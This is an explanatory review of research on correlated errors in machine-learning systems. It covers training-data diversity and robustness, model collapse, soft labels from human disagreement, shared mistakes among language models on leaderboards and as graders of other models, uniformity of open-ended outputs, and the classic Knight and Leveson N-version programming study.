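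The same pattern appeared when Nguyen and colleagues combined models instead of data. They trained one model on YFCC and another on LAION and averaged their outputs with equal weight. This ensemble followed the same trend as a single model trained on the mixture, and an ensemble of six models, one per source, behaved the same way. An ensemble may still be more accurate on both the ordinary and the shifted test, but its robustness at a given accuracy did not exceed that of its best member.

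### Does variety survive fine-tuning?

The CLIP models in these experiments classified the test images without further training on the task. Many organisations instead fine-tune foundation models, which means they continue the training on their own examples. In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked whether the variety of the original data still matters after fine-tuning.

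Ramanujan and colleagues trained models on various image collections, then fine-tuned them all to identify 182 animal species in about 130,000 photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. They tested the models on pictures from the same cameras on different days and from cameras in other places. Models first trained on ImageNet were much more robust to the change of camera than models trained only on the wildlife photographs. The researchers then varied the first stage of training to see what produced the benefit.

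In experiments by Ramanujan and colleagues, the number of pre-training images affected robustness most. Models pre-trained on only 5,000 images were about as robust as those with no pre-training, while 25,000 images gave a clear improvement. Detailed labels helped somewhat. Robustness fell slightly when ImageNet's 1,000 classes were merged into 232 broader ones, and noticeably when the number of classes was cut from 37 to 17. Pre-training with even five very broad classes still made models much more robust than no pre-training.

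The variety of the images made no measurable difference to robustness. In one experiment, Ramanujan and colleagues kept the total at 60,000 images and compared having four times as many classes with having four times as many images of each class. Robustness was the same, and repeating the experiment with 300,000 images gave the same result. In another experiment, they again fixed the total number of images and used 16 broad classes, such as "dog", each made up of 4, 8 or 12 narrower ones, such as breeds. The number of narrower classes had no effect on robustness. It also did not matter whether the classes in the first stage of training were animals or inanimate objects, although the final task involved only animals.

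Ramanujan and colleagues asked a different question from Fang and colleagues, so their findings conflict less than they seem to. After fine-tuning, every model has been trained on the same 130,000 wildlife photographs, which may leave less for the original data to contribute. Ramanujan and colleagues even fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP models, which were trained on 400 million images, and found that they followed the same trend as models that started from ImageNet. In the earlier experiments, the number of images changed how well a model did its final task without changing its robustness, but here it determines how much general knowledge of images a model brings to a task it learns later.

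Cutting the number of subclasses to a third still leaves thousands of different photographs, and Ramanujan and colleagues note that their result would fail in an extreme case, such as a dataset that repeats one image. They suggest that more variety helps little beyond a certain level. Their experiment with fractals, which are abstract computer-generated patterns, is consistent with this. Models first trained on fractals were more robust than models with no first stage of training, but much less robust than models first trained on the same number of natural images.

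So variety could matter a great deal at the low end and hardly at all above it, but the evidence for the second claim comes mainly from one task. Ramanujan and colleagues point out that on some other tasks, including one with satellite images, pretraining doesn't produce the jump in robustness they were trying to explain. The experiments on CLIP, mixtures and fine-tuning date from 2022 and 2023 and mostly used models that are small by current standards, so they are more useful for separating causes than for predicting the size of the effects in a current system.

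### Training on model outputs

Ramanujan and colleagues used Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions, to generate 150,000 images of ImageNet's classes. Models first trained on these images were about as robust as models first trained on 150,000 real photographs. With a million images, the models trained on generated ones were slightly less robust. This may be partly because the generated images were repetitive. They used 80 descriptions per class, so 150,000 images amount to about two per description, and a million would amount to about twelve if they used the same descriptions.

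A single round like this is less worrying than a chain in which each model learns from the output of the one before, because rare cases can disappear along the chain. This loss is known as model collapse, and simple arithmetic shows how it can happen even if every model learns perfectly.

Suppose 0.2% of real documents mention a rare disease, and a developer trains a model on 1,000 real documents. On average two of them will mention the disease, but there is a 13.5% chance that none will. The developer then trains a second model on 1,000 documents written by the first, and so on, and each model writes about the disease exactly as often as its training documents did. The share of documents about the disease drifts up and down by chance. Once it reaches zero it stays there, because later models have no examples to learn from. The chance that the disease has vanished is about 71% by the tenth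 training set, and 99.8% if the chain continues for long enough.

Common cases are much less likely to disappear. A topic in 20% of documents would have to lose all of its roughly 200 examples, which takes many rounds of bad luck. A developer who checks only the average quality of the output could therefore miss the loss of rare cases for some time.

If the developer keeps the original 1,000 real documents and adds each model's output to them, the disease can never leave the training set as long as it appears in the originals. Each round also adds less drift, because each new batch is a smaller part of the growing total. Let v be the variance, due to chance, of the disease's share in a single sample of 1,000 real documents. The second batch adds at most v/4 and the third at most v/9, and the total variance never exceeds 1.65v, however long the chain runs. If the developer instead discards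 the old data, the second and third batches each add almost a full v, and the variance keeps growing for hundreds of rounds.

Keeping old data can't restore a case that the original sample missed; restoring it takes fresh real documents. Keeping old data also protects less if the models produce typical outputs too often, as they do when a developer sets them to avoid unlikely words. Suppose 30% of writers use one spelling and 70% another, and each model squares these odds when it writes. If each later model trains only on the previous one's output, the rarer spelling falls from 30% to 15.5% after one model, 3.3% after two and 0.1% after three. If the developer keeps the original documents but goes on adding output, the decline is slower but continues, because the originals are a shrinking share of the total. If real documents always make up half of the training set, the rarer spelling's share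 of that set settles at about 17%.

Real models copy imperfectly and can combine what they learned into outputs that were not in their training data. Developers also select which outputs to train on, which could reduce or worsen the loss of rare cases. But the arithmetic does show that it matters whether the real data contains the rare cases and whether real data remains a substantial part of each new training set.

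### Seven cats and three dogs

Majority voting on labels can remove rare answers in a single step. If seven out of ten people call a blurred photograph a cat and three call it a dog, the majority label is "cat", while the soft label is 70% cat and 30% dog.

During training, a classifier gives each class a probability, and the training program adjusts it to reduce a penalty called cross-entropy. With a majority label, the penalty is −ln q, where q is the probability that the model gives to "cat". With the soft label it is −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q). The penalties for three possible answers are:

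| Model's probability for "cat" | Penalty with majority label | Penalty with soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 1.39 |

The majority label rewards the model for being as certain as possible. The soft label penalises certainty heavily, and its loss is lowest when the model's confidence is exactly 70%. If a model had reached 99%, the majority label would push its confidence up slightly, while the soft label would push it down much more strongly.

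Both models would answer "cat" for this photograph, so a test that counts only correct answers would score them the same, and any gain in accuracy has to come from other images. The soft label gives the model some evidence about which features cats and dogs share, which could help it with an unfamiliar animal or make it harder to fool.

A label that records the share of annotators who chose each answer is imprecise when there are few annotators. The standard error of a 70% share among ten people is about 14 percentage points, so another ten might easily split evenly.

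### Human disagreement and robustness

Researchers need many judgments of the same images to test whether soft labels help. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called CIFAR-10H by collecting 511,400 judgments of the 10,000 small images in the test set of CIFAR-10, a widely used collection. Each image shows an animal or vehicle from one of ten classes, and about 51 people classified each one.

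Peterson and colleagues trained eight types of neural network on these images, using either the ordinary single labels or the full spread of human answers. They then tested the networks on images increasingly unlike the training set. The hardest test used animals and objects that only loosely fitted the ten classes, such as zebras under "horse" and gazelles under "deer".

Soft labels raised accuracy for every network on every test. Average accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and from 49.4% to 51.4% on the hardest test. The networks trained on soft labels were also much less confident when they were wrong, but only slightly less confident when they were right.

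This experiment directly measured performance under distribution shift, and the gain from soft labels was larger where the shift was greater. But the gain was small, since accuracy still fell by 33.1 points from the ordinary test to the hardest one, compared with 34.1 without soft labels. Peterson and colleagues also didn't calculate effective robustness. A network that gains one point on ordinary images might be expected to gain one or two on harder ones anyway, so their results don't show whether soft labels improve accuracy on harder images by more than that.

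They then tested whether the benefit came from human disagreement or from soft labels of any kind. They compared the human soft labels with labels averaged over a whole class, so that every cat photograph had the same small share of "dog", and with mixup, a method that blends pairs of images and their labels without any human votes. Labels specific to each image gave the best match to human answers. But on new images, mixup led to a lower penalty than the human soft labels with one network, and the class averages did with another. Part of the benefit on new images may therefore come from discouraging overconfidence.

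Peterson and colleagues also tested resistance to adversarial attacks, in which an attacker makes tiny changes to an image's pixels so that a model misclassifies it. The networks had first trained on 50,000 other CIFAR-10 images, then trained further on either single or soft labels. The simpler attack changes the pixels once, in the direction that most increases the network's penalty. Soft labels improved accuracy against this attack in five of the eight networks, reduced it in two and left one unchanged. Average accuracy was about 25% with soft labels, compared with 21% with single labels.

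Soft labels roughly halved the penalty, but didn't prevent most of the mistakes. For one network, the penalty fell from 6.1 to 3.1, which corresponds to raising the probability given to the correct class from 0.2% to about 4.5%. A network that gives "cat" a probability of 4.5% will usually still answer something else. Soft labels did make the network less certain of its mistakes, which is useful if someone checks uncertain cases.

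Against a stronger attack that repeats the change many times, accuracy fell to 0% with single labels and 1% with soft ones. Peterson and colleagues say that networks without special defences are expected to fail this test. Their claim that human labels confer robustness to attacks is still too strong, because soft labels gave modest protection against the weak attack and practically none against this one.

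### Fit to human disagreement

More recent comparisons of soft and single labels have instead mostly measured how closely a model's probabilities match the spread of people's answers. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of a comparison from November 2025, did this with three datasets. ChaosNLI has about 100 answers per item on whether one sentence follows from another. POPQUORN has about seven politeness ratings per text. The third is a selection of 1,103 CIFAR-10H images that includes many on which people disagreed.

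Singh and colleagues used existing models to turn each text or image into a list of numbers, and trained only a small classifier on top. They measured its distance from the annotators with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the model's probabilities equal the shares of votes. For the cat photograph, a model that says 70% has a divergence of 0, and one that says 99% has a divergence of 0.78. These are their averages over ten training runs:

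| Dataset | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, soft labels | Divergence, majority labels | Divergence, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| POPQUORN | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |
| CIFAR-10H selection | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |

Accuracy improved significantly on ChaosNLI and didn't change significantly on POPQUORN or the images. The divergence fell on all three, by 13% on ChaosNLI, 16% on POPQUORN and 32% on the images, which is an average of about 20%. Singh and colleagues give the average reduction as 32%, but that is the figure for the images alone.

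Training on soft labels directly minimises divergence, so a lower divergence is expected. A more informative result is that the correlation between the annotators' uncertainty about an item and the model's uncertainty rose from 0.13 to 0.28 on ChaosNLI, though it is still weak.

Singh and colleagues report "improved robustness", by which they mean that the classifiers could train for longer before their results on held-out examples got worse. They didn't test the classifiers under distribution shift or attack. Their experiment therefore supports using soft labels to represent disagreement, but doesn't show whether soft labels make a system less fragile.

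They argue that when people legitimately disagree, the spread of their answers is the correct target and not a noisy estimate of one. This is plausible for politeness, since there may be no fact about whether a request is polite beyond how people take it. It is much less plausible for the photograph, because the animal is either a cat or a dog. If 95% of the photographs that people labeled "cat" by seven to three really showed cats, a well-calibrated model should assign "cat" a probability of 95%, and the annotators' 70% would be too low.

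Training can preserve people's disagreement without soft labels. In the May 2026 workshop paper *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh trained a network on CIFAR-10H with one label per image, but drew a new label at random from the human votes before each pass through the data. Over 200 passes, a photograph that 70% of people called a cat and 30% called a dog would be labelled a cat about 140 times and a dog about 60 times. Averaged over the draws, the penalty is exactly the same as with a soft label.

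Fresh draws and soft labels also gave almost the same results. On held-out images, the penalty measured against the human votes was 0.505 with fresh draws, 0.510 with soft labels and 0.728 with majority labels. Accuracy was 87.0%, 86.9% and 85.7% respectively, while mixup reached 88.2%. Permanently discarding the minority votes therefore worsens the fit to human answers, and a developer whose software accepts only single labels can avoid this by drawing new labels from the votes on each pass.

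Gheibi and Ghazizadeh also simulated having only 5, 10, 25 or 50 votes per image. Fresh draws and two similar methods that cycle through the recorded votes gave a lower penalty than soft labels in all 12 comparisons. With five votes, the penalty was 0.560 for fresh draws and 0.586 for soft labels. But each comparison used only five training runs, and none of the differences remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

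As a check, they gave each image the votes for some other image, and accuracy fell to 12%, close to random guessing. They conclude that the pattern of disagreement has to match the image. But the swap also gave most images the wrong majority answer, which would make any classifier inaccurate. A better test would keep each image's majority answer and swap only the minority votes.

The closest they came to testing robustness was checking whether the network could detect images from outside its ten classes, including pictures of house numbers. Single labels drawn from the votes did somewhat better than soft labels on most measures. They left majority labels out of this comparison, so it can't show whether keeping people's disagreement helps a model detect such images.

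## How often language models make the same mistakes

Researchers can detect correlated errors only by giving several models the same cases. Public leaderboards make this convenient for language models, because they record how hundreds of models answered the same multiple-choice questions. It is easy to count the mistakes that two models share, but much harder to work out how many they would share if they were unrelated, and researchers disagree about how to do it.

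### Matching wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. It excluded questions that either model got right, because two good models agree on most questions just by both being right. The data came from two leaderboards. The one run by Hugging Face, a model-hosting company, had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, and Stanford University's Helm had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions.

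When two language models both answered a Helm question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each Helm question has three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% by chance. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm matched more often than they would by chance.

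Models from the same company made matching mistakes more often than other pairs, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm, with the other measured factors held equal. Sharing a base architecture was associated with a further 7.6 points on Hugging Face. (Many of the Helm models have no published architecture.) Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched more often than two models of average accuracy, by 5.0 points on Hugging Face and 13.5 on Helm. A buyer who picks the best models from two different companies may therefore get less variety than they expect.

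In one unusual case on Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions (roughly 3,100), and they gave different wrong answers on only about four of those. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that the two models are related, but separately built models seem unlikely to match so closely.

The effect of accuracy on shared mistakes is harder to interpret. Good models get few questions wrong, and those questions may have an unusually tempting wrong option. Some may have a faulty answer key, in which case every model that gives the right answer appears to make the same mistake.

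### Similarity and capability

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a different measure, which starts from how often two models would agree given their accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time are both right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. An older measure, which Geirhos and colleagues developed to compare image classifiers with people, counts only agreement beyond that level:

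similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A score of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracies would, and a score of 1 means they always agree. The older measure treats any two wrong answers as agreement, while the measure from Goel and colleagues counts them as agreement only if they are the same. It also uses the probability each model gives to every option, instead of only its top choice. Two models that favour opposite answers by 51% to 49% are almost identical, although their top choices differ.

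They applied this measure to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard, sorted into five bands by accuracy. For each model they calculated its average similarity to models in the same band from other developers, so that successive versions of one product wouldn't account for the result. Similarity rose with accuracy on both sets of questions. The trend was stronger among models trained further to follow instructions. Models with an unusual architecture called Mamba didn't seem different enough to reverse the trend.

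### Easy and hard questions

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, object that these baselines ignore the difficulty of the questions. (Nikhil Garg is also a co-author of the paper by Kim and colleagues.) Suppose that a test contains equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and that two unrelated models are each right on 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones. Within each group, one model's result reveals nothing about the other's:

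| | Both right | Both wrong | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 90.25% | 0.25% | 90.5% |
| Hard questions | 20.25% | 30.25% | 50.5% |
| Whole test | 55.25% | 15.25% | 70.5% |
| Prediction from accuracy alone | 49% | 9% | 58% |

Each model answers 70% of the whole test correctly, so the accuracy baseline predicts that they will agree on 58% of the questions. They agree on 70.5%, so the older formula gives them a similarity of 0.30, even though they have nothing in common except the questions.

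A similar problem affects the count of matching wrong answers. Suppose three-quarters of the models that get a question wrong choose the same wrong option, and an eighth choose each of the other two. Two unrelated models that both got the question wrong would then match 59% of the time, almost exactly the average rate on Helm.

To allow for difficulty, Jo and colleagues used item response theory, which exam researchers developed to separate the ability of candidates from the difficulty of questions. It estimates the probability that a model gets an item right as

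Φ(aθ + d)

where θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the item is, a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the result into a probability. They treated every answer option as a separate item, which a model gets right by choosing the correct option or by not choosing a wrong one. Helm's 14,042 questions became 56,168 items, and the model could record that a particular wrong option was tempting. They then measured whether two models departed from these predictions in the same way.

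When Jo and colleagues did not account for the difficulty of the questions, most models on both leaderboards seemed strongly correlated, as in the earlier work. Accounting for difficulty shrank the correlations substantially, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. The earlier researchers may therefore have mostly measured how difficult the questions were.

But Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the same models' answers, and this can hide a monoculture. Suppose someone tests ten copies of one model. The copies are either all right or all wrong on each question, so each question looks either trivial or impossible, and difficulty seems to explain all of their agreement. If ten unrelated models then get half of the "impossible" questions right, those questions are only moderately hard, and it is surprising that all ten copies failed them.

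How correlated models seem can depend on which other models are analysed with them. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models on Helm, the models seemed almost uncorrelated, although they probably share much of their design and training data. The correlation appeared as the researchers added models from other companies. They found the same pattern with 57 small models they trained to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty of these were random forests, which combine many decision trees. The forests seemed unrelated when analysed alone, but clearly correlated once the analysis included other kinds of model and 25 artificial ones whose successes were independent.

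Jo and colleagues proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain any pattern of agreement, so better statistics can't determine which baseline is right. In the extreme case, the baseline gives each model its own chance of success on each question and sets every chance to 0% or 100% to match what happened, which leaves no correlation to explain. An analyst therefore has to decide in advance which kinds of agreement count as expected. Jo and colleagues recommend checking whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable choices.

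The difficult case is a question that is hard only for models trained on the same text. If many web pages repeat a false claim, models trained on those pages will tend to choose the matching wrong option, and an analysis using item response theory will classify that option as tempting. Critics of monoculture would say that this is what worries them. Giving the same questions to people, or to models trained on different text, would help show whether they choose the same wrong option.

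Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, and concluded that difficulty didn't explain why similarity rises with capability. Their check is useful for understanding that trend, but it doesn't remove the agreement that comes from averaging over easy and hard questions together.

Jo and colleagues found firmer evidence on the Hugging Face leaderboard by allowing each model two kinds of ability instead of one. The models then fell into two clusters that lined up with developer and model family, but not closely with overall accuracy or strength in particular subjects. They conclude that the leaderboard has some monoculture. On Helm, a single scale of ability described the models well, which could mean either that the models are independent or that the collection is too uniform to reveal what they share. Jo and colleagues favour the second explanation,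 partly because Helm contains only closed models, though elsewhere they say that it includes open ones too.

The reason two models are wrong about the same case makes no immediate difference to someone who relies on both, but it affects how to respond. If the case is simply hard, another supplier's model will probably fail too, but if the cause is shared training, a model trained on different data might succeed.

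### Models that grade other models

Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers because it is much cheaper than paying people, but mistakes that the two models share make the grades unreliable. Suppose a judge model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and it accepts answers that match its own and rejects the rest. The model it grades is right on 60 questions, but the judge is wrong on 5 of those, so it accepts 55 correct answers and rejects 5. Both models are wrong on another 15 questions. If their wrong answers match on a third of these, the judge accepts 5 of them and the score is 60, which happens to equal the true score. If they match on 60%, the judge accepts 9 and the score is 64.

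Kim and colleagues found this inflation when they used each company's best model to judge the other Helm models. The judges overrated weaker models, especially those from their own company. They underrated models more accurate than themselves, because a judge that gets a question wrong marks the correct answer as a mistake.

Goel and colleagues had nine judge models each decide whether 39 models had answered 8,707 questions correctly in free text, without seeing the official answers. They measured similarity separately, from multiple-choice versions of the questions. Judges gave higher grades to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this was because the more similar models were also more accurate. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. In one case, a large Qwen model graded a small Qwen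 model as 71% correct and a large Llama model as 67% correct, although the small Qwen model's multiple-choice accuracy was 41% and the Llama model's was 51%.

Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, after the tendency of human recruiters to favour people like themselves. The comparison may suggest too much, because a judge that makes the same mistakes as another model will overrate it even without any preference for its style or origin. Either way, a developer can't get an unbiased grade just by choosing a judge from a different company, and needs to check the judge against some answers that people have verified.

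Similarity also seems to limit what one model can learn from another. Goel and colleagues had small models label training examples for larger ones, in 12 pairings on 15 tasks. The larger models improved by 7.4 points on average, from 75.1%, and they improved most on tasks where they and the small models had made different mistakes. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but only −0.35 after allowing for the gap in accuracy between the two models. Goel and colleagues caution that none of this establishes causation, which would require a way to make a model less similar to others without making it worse.

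### Fifteen models on Colombian law

Voting helps only to the extent that errors are independent, as the arithmetic of three models showed. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much shared errors reduce that benefit in practice. It tested 15 current models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3%, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

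Manrique and colleagues conclude from these figures that majority voting doesn't help, but it would help someone who doesn't know which model is best for Colombian law. The models' average accuracy was 74.6%, so the vote was almost 10 points better than a model picked at random, and it beat 11 of the 15. It was worse than the best four, so someone who already knows which model is best should use that model.

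The majority vote still fell well short of the roughly 98% accuracy it would have reached if the 15 models had kept their individual accuracies but made independent errors. Manrique and colleagues also report that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. They don't give a chance rate, but two models guessing randomly among three wrong options would match a third of the time.

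The figure of 98.4% can't show how much knowledge the vote wasted. If 15 people who knew no law guessed at random among four options, at least one of them would be right on 98.7% of the questions. The figure is therefore weak support for the claim by Manrique and colleagues that the models collectively know the answer but that no way of combining them recovers it.

Some of the shared failures came from the questions. All 15 models missed the same five questions, and the study's review of the hardest ones found several that referred to a document the models hadn't been given, one about a court ruling too recent for the models to have learned about, and one with an error in its answer options. These questions were difficult in Jo and colleagues' sense, and a more varied set of models would have failed most of them too. Other failures followed patterns that could well be common to language models,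 such as avoiding "none of the above" when a more specific option looked plausible.

Manrique and colleagues also grouped the models by how often they chose the same option. The strongest models clustered together regardless of who made them. They take this as a sign that shared answers reflect competence more than common training. But their measure doesn't adjust for accuracy, and accurate models often agree because they are both right. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 86.9%, had to agree on at least 77% of questions even if they never made the same mistake. For the two weakest models, that minimum is 16%. Clusters based on this measure would follow accuracy even if all the models were unrelated, so the result does little to show where the shared errors come from.

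### Résumés and forecasts

Multiple-choice questions are unlike most of the work people give language models. Kim and colleagues also asked 20 models to rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. The researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs by hand, and defined a model's error as its rating minus the human rating. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65.

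Some of that correlation arises because the models' errors are measured against a human rating. If the human rater was too generous to one applicant, every model that rated the applicant fairly would seem too harsh, and the models' errors would match. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings are subjective. Having several people rate each résumé would reduce the problem.

They then simulated a market in which up to 20 firms each picked one of the models at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Random ranking is an odd standard for a good hiring system, though, because firms that all ranked applicants perfectly would interview the same quarter and leave out the other 75%. The simulation shows that different models make similar selections,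 but the 20% includes people whom the firms were right to reject.

Language models also make similar errors in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Spiro measured each error as the model's probability minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and it was 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concludes that the models act like one forecaster whose answers vary randomly.

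That conclusion doesn't follow, because all forecasters' errors on a question are measured against the same outcome, which makes the errors correlate even if the forecasts are unrelated. If two people each picked probabilities at random between 0 and 100% without reading the questions, and half the events happened, the correlation between their errors would be 0.75. Both guesses would be too low whenever an event happened and too high whenever it didn't. Spiro compares 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but takes that range from earlier research instead of calculating it for Metaculus forecasters on the same questions.

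All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is a better sign of a shared flaw. Averaging their forecasts wouldn't remove this error, because all three make it in the same direction.

Spiro also looked for signs that people had adopted the models' errors. On 179 questions that were open both before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, the Metaculus crowd moved slightly towards the models' forecasts, but it also moved towards the truth, as forecasters do when news arrives. After allowing for that, the crowd moved an estimated 2.3% of the way from its old forecast to the models', with a 95% confidence interval of −2.7% to 7.3%. Spiro notes that the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect that small.

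The timing also limits the test. Spiro took the crowd's later forecast from the first update after 1 February 2023, about two months after the launch. None of the three models existed yet, so forecasters could only have consulted earlier ones. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, so they had little reason to defer to a chatbot. Their average squared error was 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best of the three models. Less skilled people might rely on a chatbot much more.

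Spiro also found that, when grouped by subject, the crowd's errors before ChatGPT correlated strongly with the models' errors (0.87). After ChatGPT the correlation was −0.28. Spiro suggests that the models had learned people's existing biases from their training data. This is plausible, but each correlation is based on five subjects, and the change between them could easily be due to chance.

### Open-ended text

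Requests for a slogan or a story have no correct answer, so researchers have to compare the texts themselves. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 100 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots and had more than 70 models answer each one 50 times. They described 25 of the models in detail. They used another model to turn each answer into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning. They then measured the similarity of two answers by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and near 0 when the texts are unrelated.

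Answers from different models had an average similarity of between 0.71 and 0.82. Some answers shared whole phrases. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases. When asked for a metaphor about time, the 25 models seemed to produce mostly two ideas, that time is a river and that time is a weaver.

These scores also need a baseline, because a cosine of 0.8 doesn't mean 80% of the content is the same. Jiang and colleagues reported that random pairs of answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but most of those pairs answered different requests. Two descriptions of iPhone cases will be more alike than a description of iPhone cases and a poem, whoever writes them. In the revised paper, they say the random pairs are only a guide to the scale.

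*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) proposed a stricter comparison, using pairs of answers that respond to the same request but express different ideas. One answer might compare time to a river and the other to a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers sorted the ideas. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61% of pairs answering the same request scored above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. That share is two to three times as high, so an effect remains, but it is far smaller than the comparison with unrelated texts suggests.

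Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute that the answers fall into two groups, one for each metaphor. They had a language model label what each answer compared time to. Of 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models, 90.2% mentioned a river and only 3.3% mentioned weaving or something related to it. The rest used many rarer comparisons. When they tested 15 newer models, 80.5% of answers mentioned a river. They are right that the answers don't form two groups, but answers that share one idea 90% of the time are, if anything, more uniform than answers split between two similarly common ideas. Answers about time were also among the least varied of the 12 subjects they tried, so they overstate how similar the models' answers are in general.

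People might choose the river too, since it is one of the oldest metaphors for time. Neither team compared the models with people on the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to, but suspected that language models had written most of the answers they had paid people to write. In an experiment by Wenger and Kenett, which Kim and colleagues mention, language models' responses to creative tasks were much more similar to one another than people's were. That result supports the critics more directly than a cosine score without a human comparison.

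How similar the answers are depends partly on the prompt. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid what most language models would say, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of different ideas didn't rise reliably, and more answers were impossible to classify.

Factual answers can be narrow as well. *What and Whose Knowledge?*, a study the University of Copenhagen announced in *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), tested 27 models on 155 topics, such as nuclear weapons, marriage and the Berlin Wall, linked to 12 countries. The researchers gave each model 200 different prompts per topic. They split about 1.7 million answers into nearly 70 million claims and grouped those that gave the same information. A model scored lower if it kept repeating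 the same few facts.

For comparison, the researchers applied the same measure to up to 40 top Google results per topic, according to the Polish technology site Spider's Web, in *Porównali 27 modeli AI. Odkryli fascynujące "ludzkie" różnice* (2026). Google's average score was 3,110. GPT-5 had the highest score of any model, 2,621, which is 15.7% lower than Google's. Spider's Web and Digital Trends, in *AI chatbots want to be your Google replacement*, both say that GPT-5 was at least 18.7% less varied than Google, but 18.7% is how much higher Google's score is than GPT-5's. The researchers consider the gap a minimum, because their way of equalising the samples favoured the models.

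The Copenhagen scores measure variety within each model, so they can't show whether different models repeat the same claims or make the same mistakes. They also don't measure truth, and a collection of web pages can be more varied because it includes false claims. Larger models were less varied than smaller ones, which fits the idea that larger models more reliably reproduce the most common patterns in their training data. Isabelle Augenstein, the study's senior author, worries that new models trained on such answers could become even less varied. But so far, Digital Trends reports, newer models have given more varied answers than older ones.

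## Faults and attacks shared by separately built systems

Language models learn from much of the same text, so nobody knows how many of their shared mistakes would remain if they had less in common. Software engineers faced a similar problem decades ago and could study it with fewer confounding factors. They wanted to run several programs for the same job side by side and let the majority decide, a method called N-version programming. The method should be very reliable if separately written programs also fail independently.

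### Twenty-seven programs for one job

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a large test of whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification, each to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on the same million random cases and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 results for a case differed from those of a trusted program.

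Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those cases.

Knight and Leveson modeled how often two or more of their 27 programs would fail on the same case if failures were independent. The chance that no program fails is the product of all 27 values of 1 − p, where p is each program's own failure rate. Subtracting this and the chance that exactly one program fails from 1 gives the chance that two or more fail. With the failure rates in the paper, the model predicts about 127 such cases in a million, with a standard deviation of about 11. The observed number was about 100 standard deviations above the prediction, and Knight and Leveson required only 2.33 to reject independence.

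In a preliminary analysis, every common fault appeared in programs from both universities, so the students' shared classrooms don't explain the common faults. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. If the two programs had failed independently, they would probably have had no failures in common.

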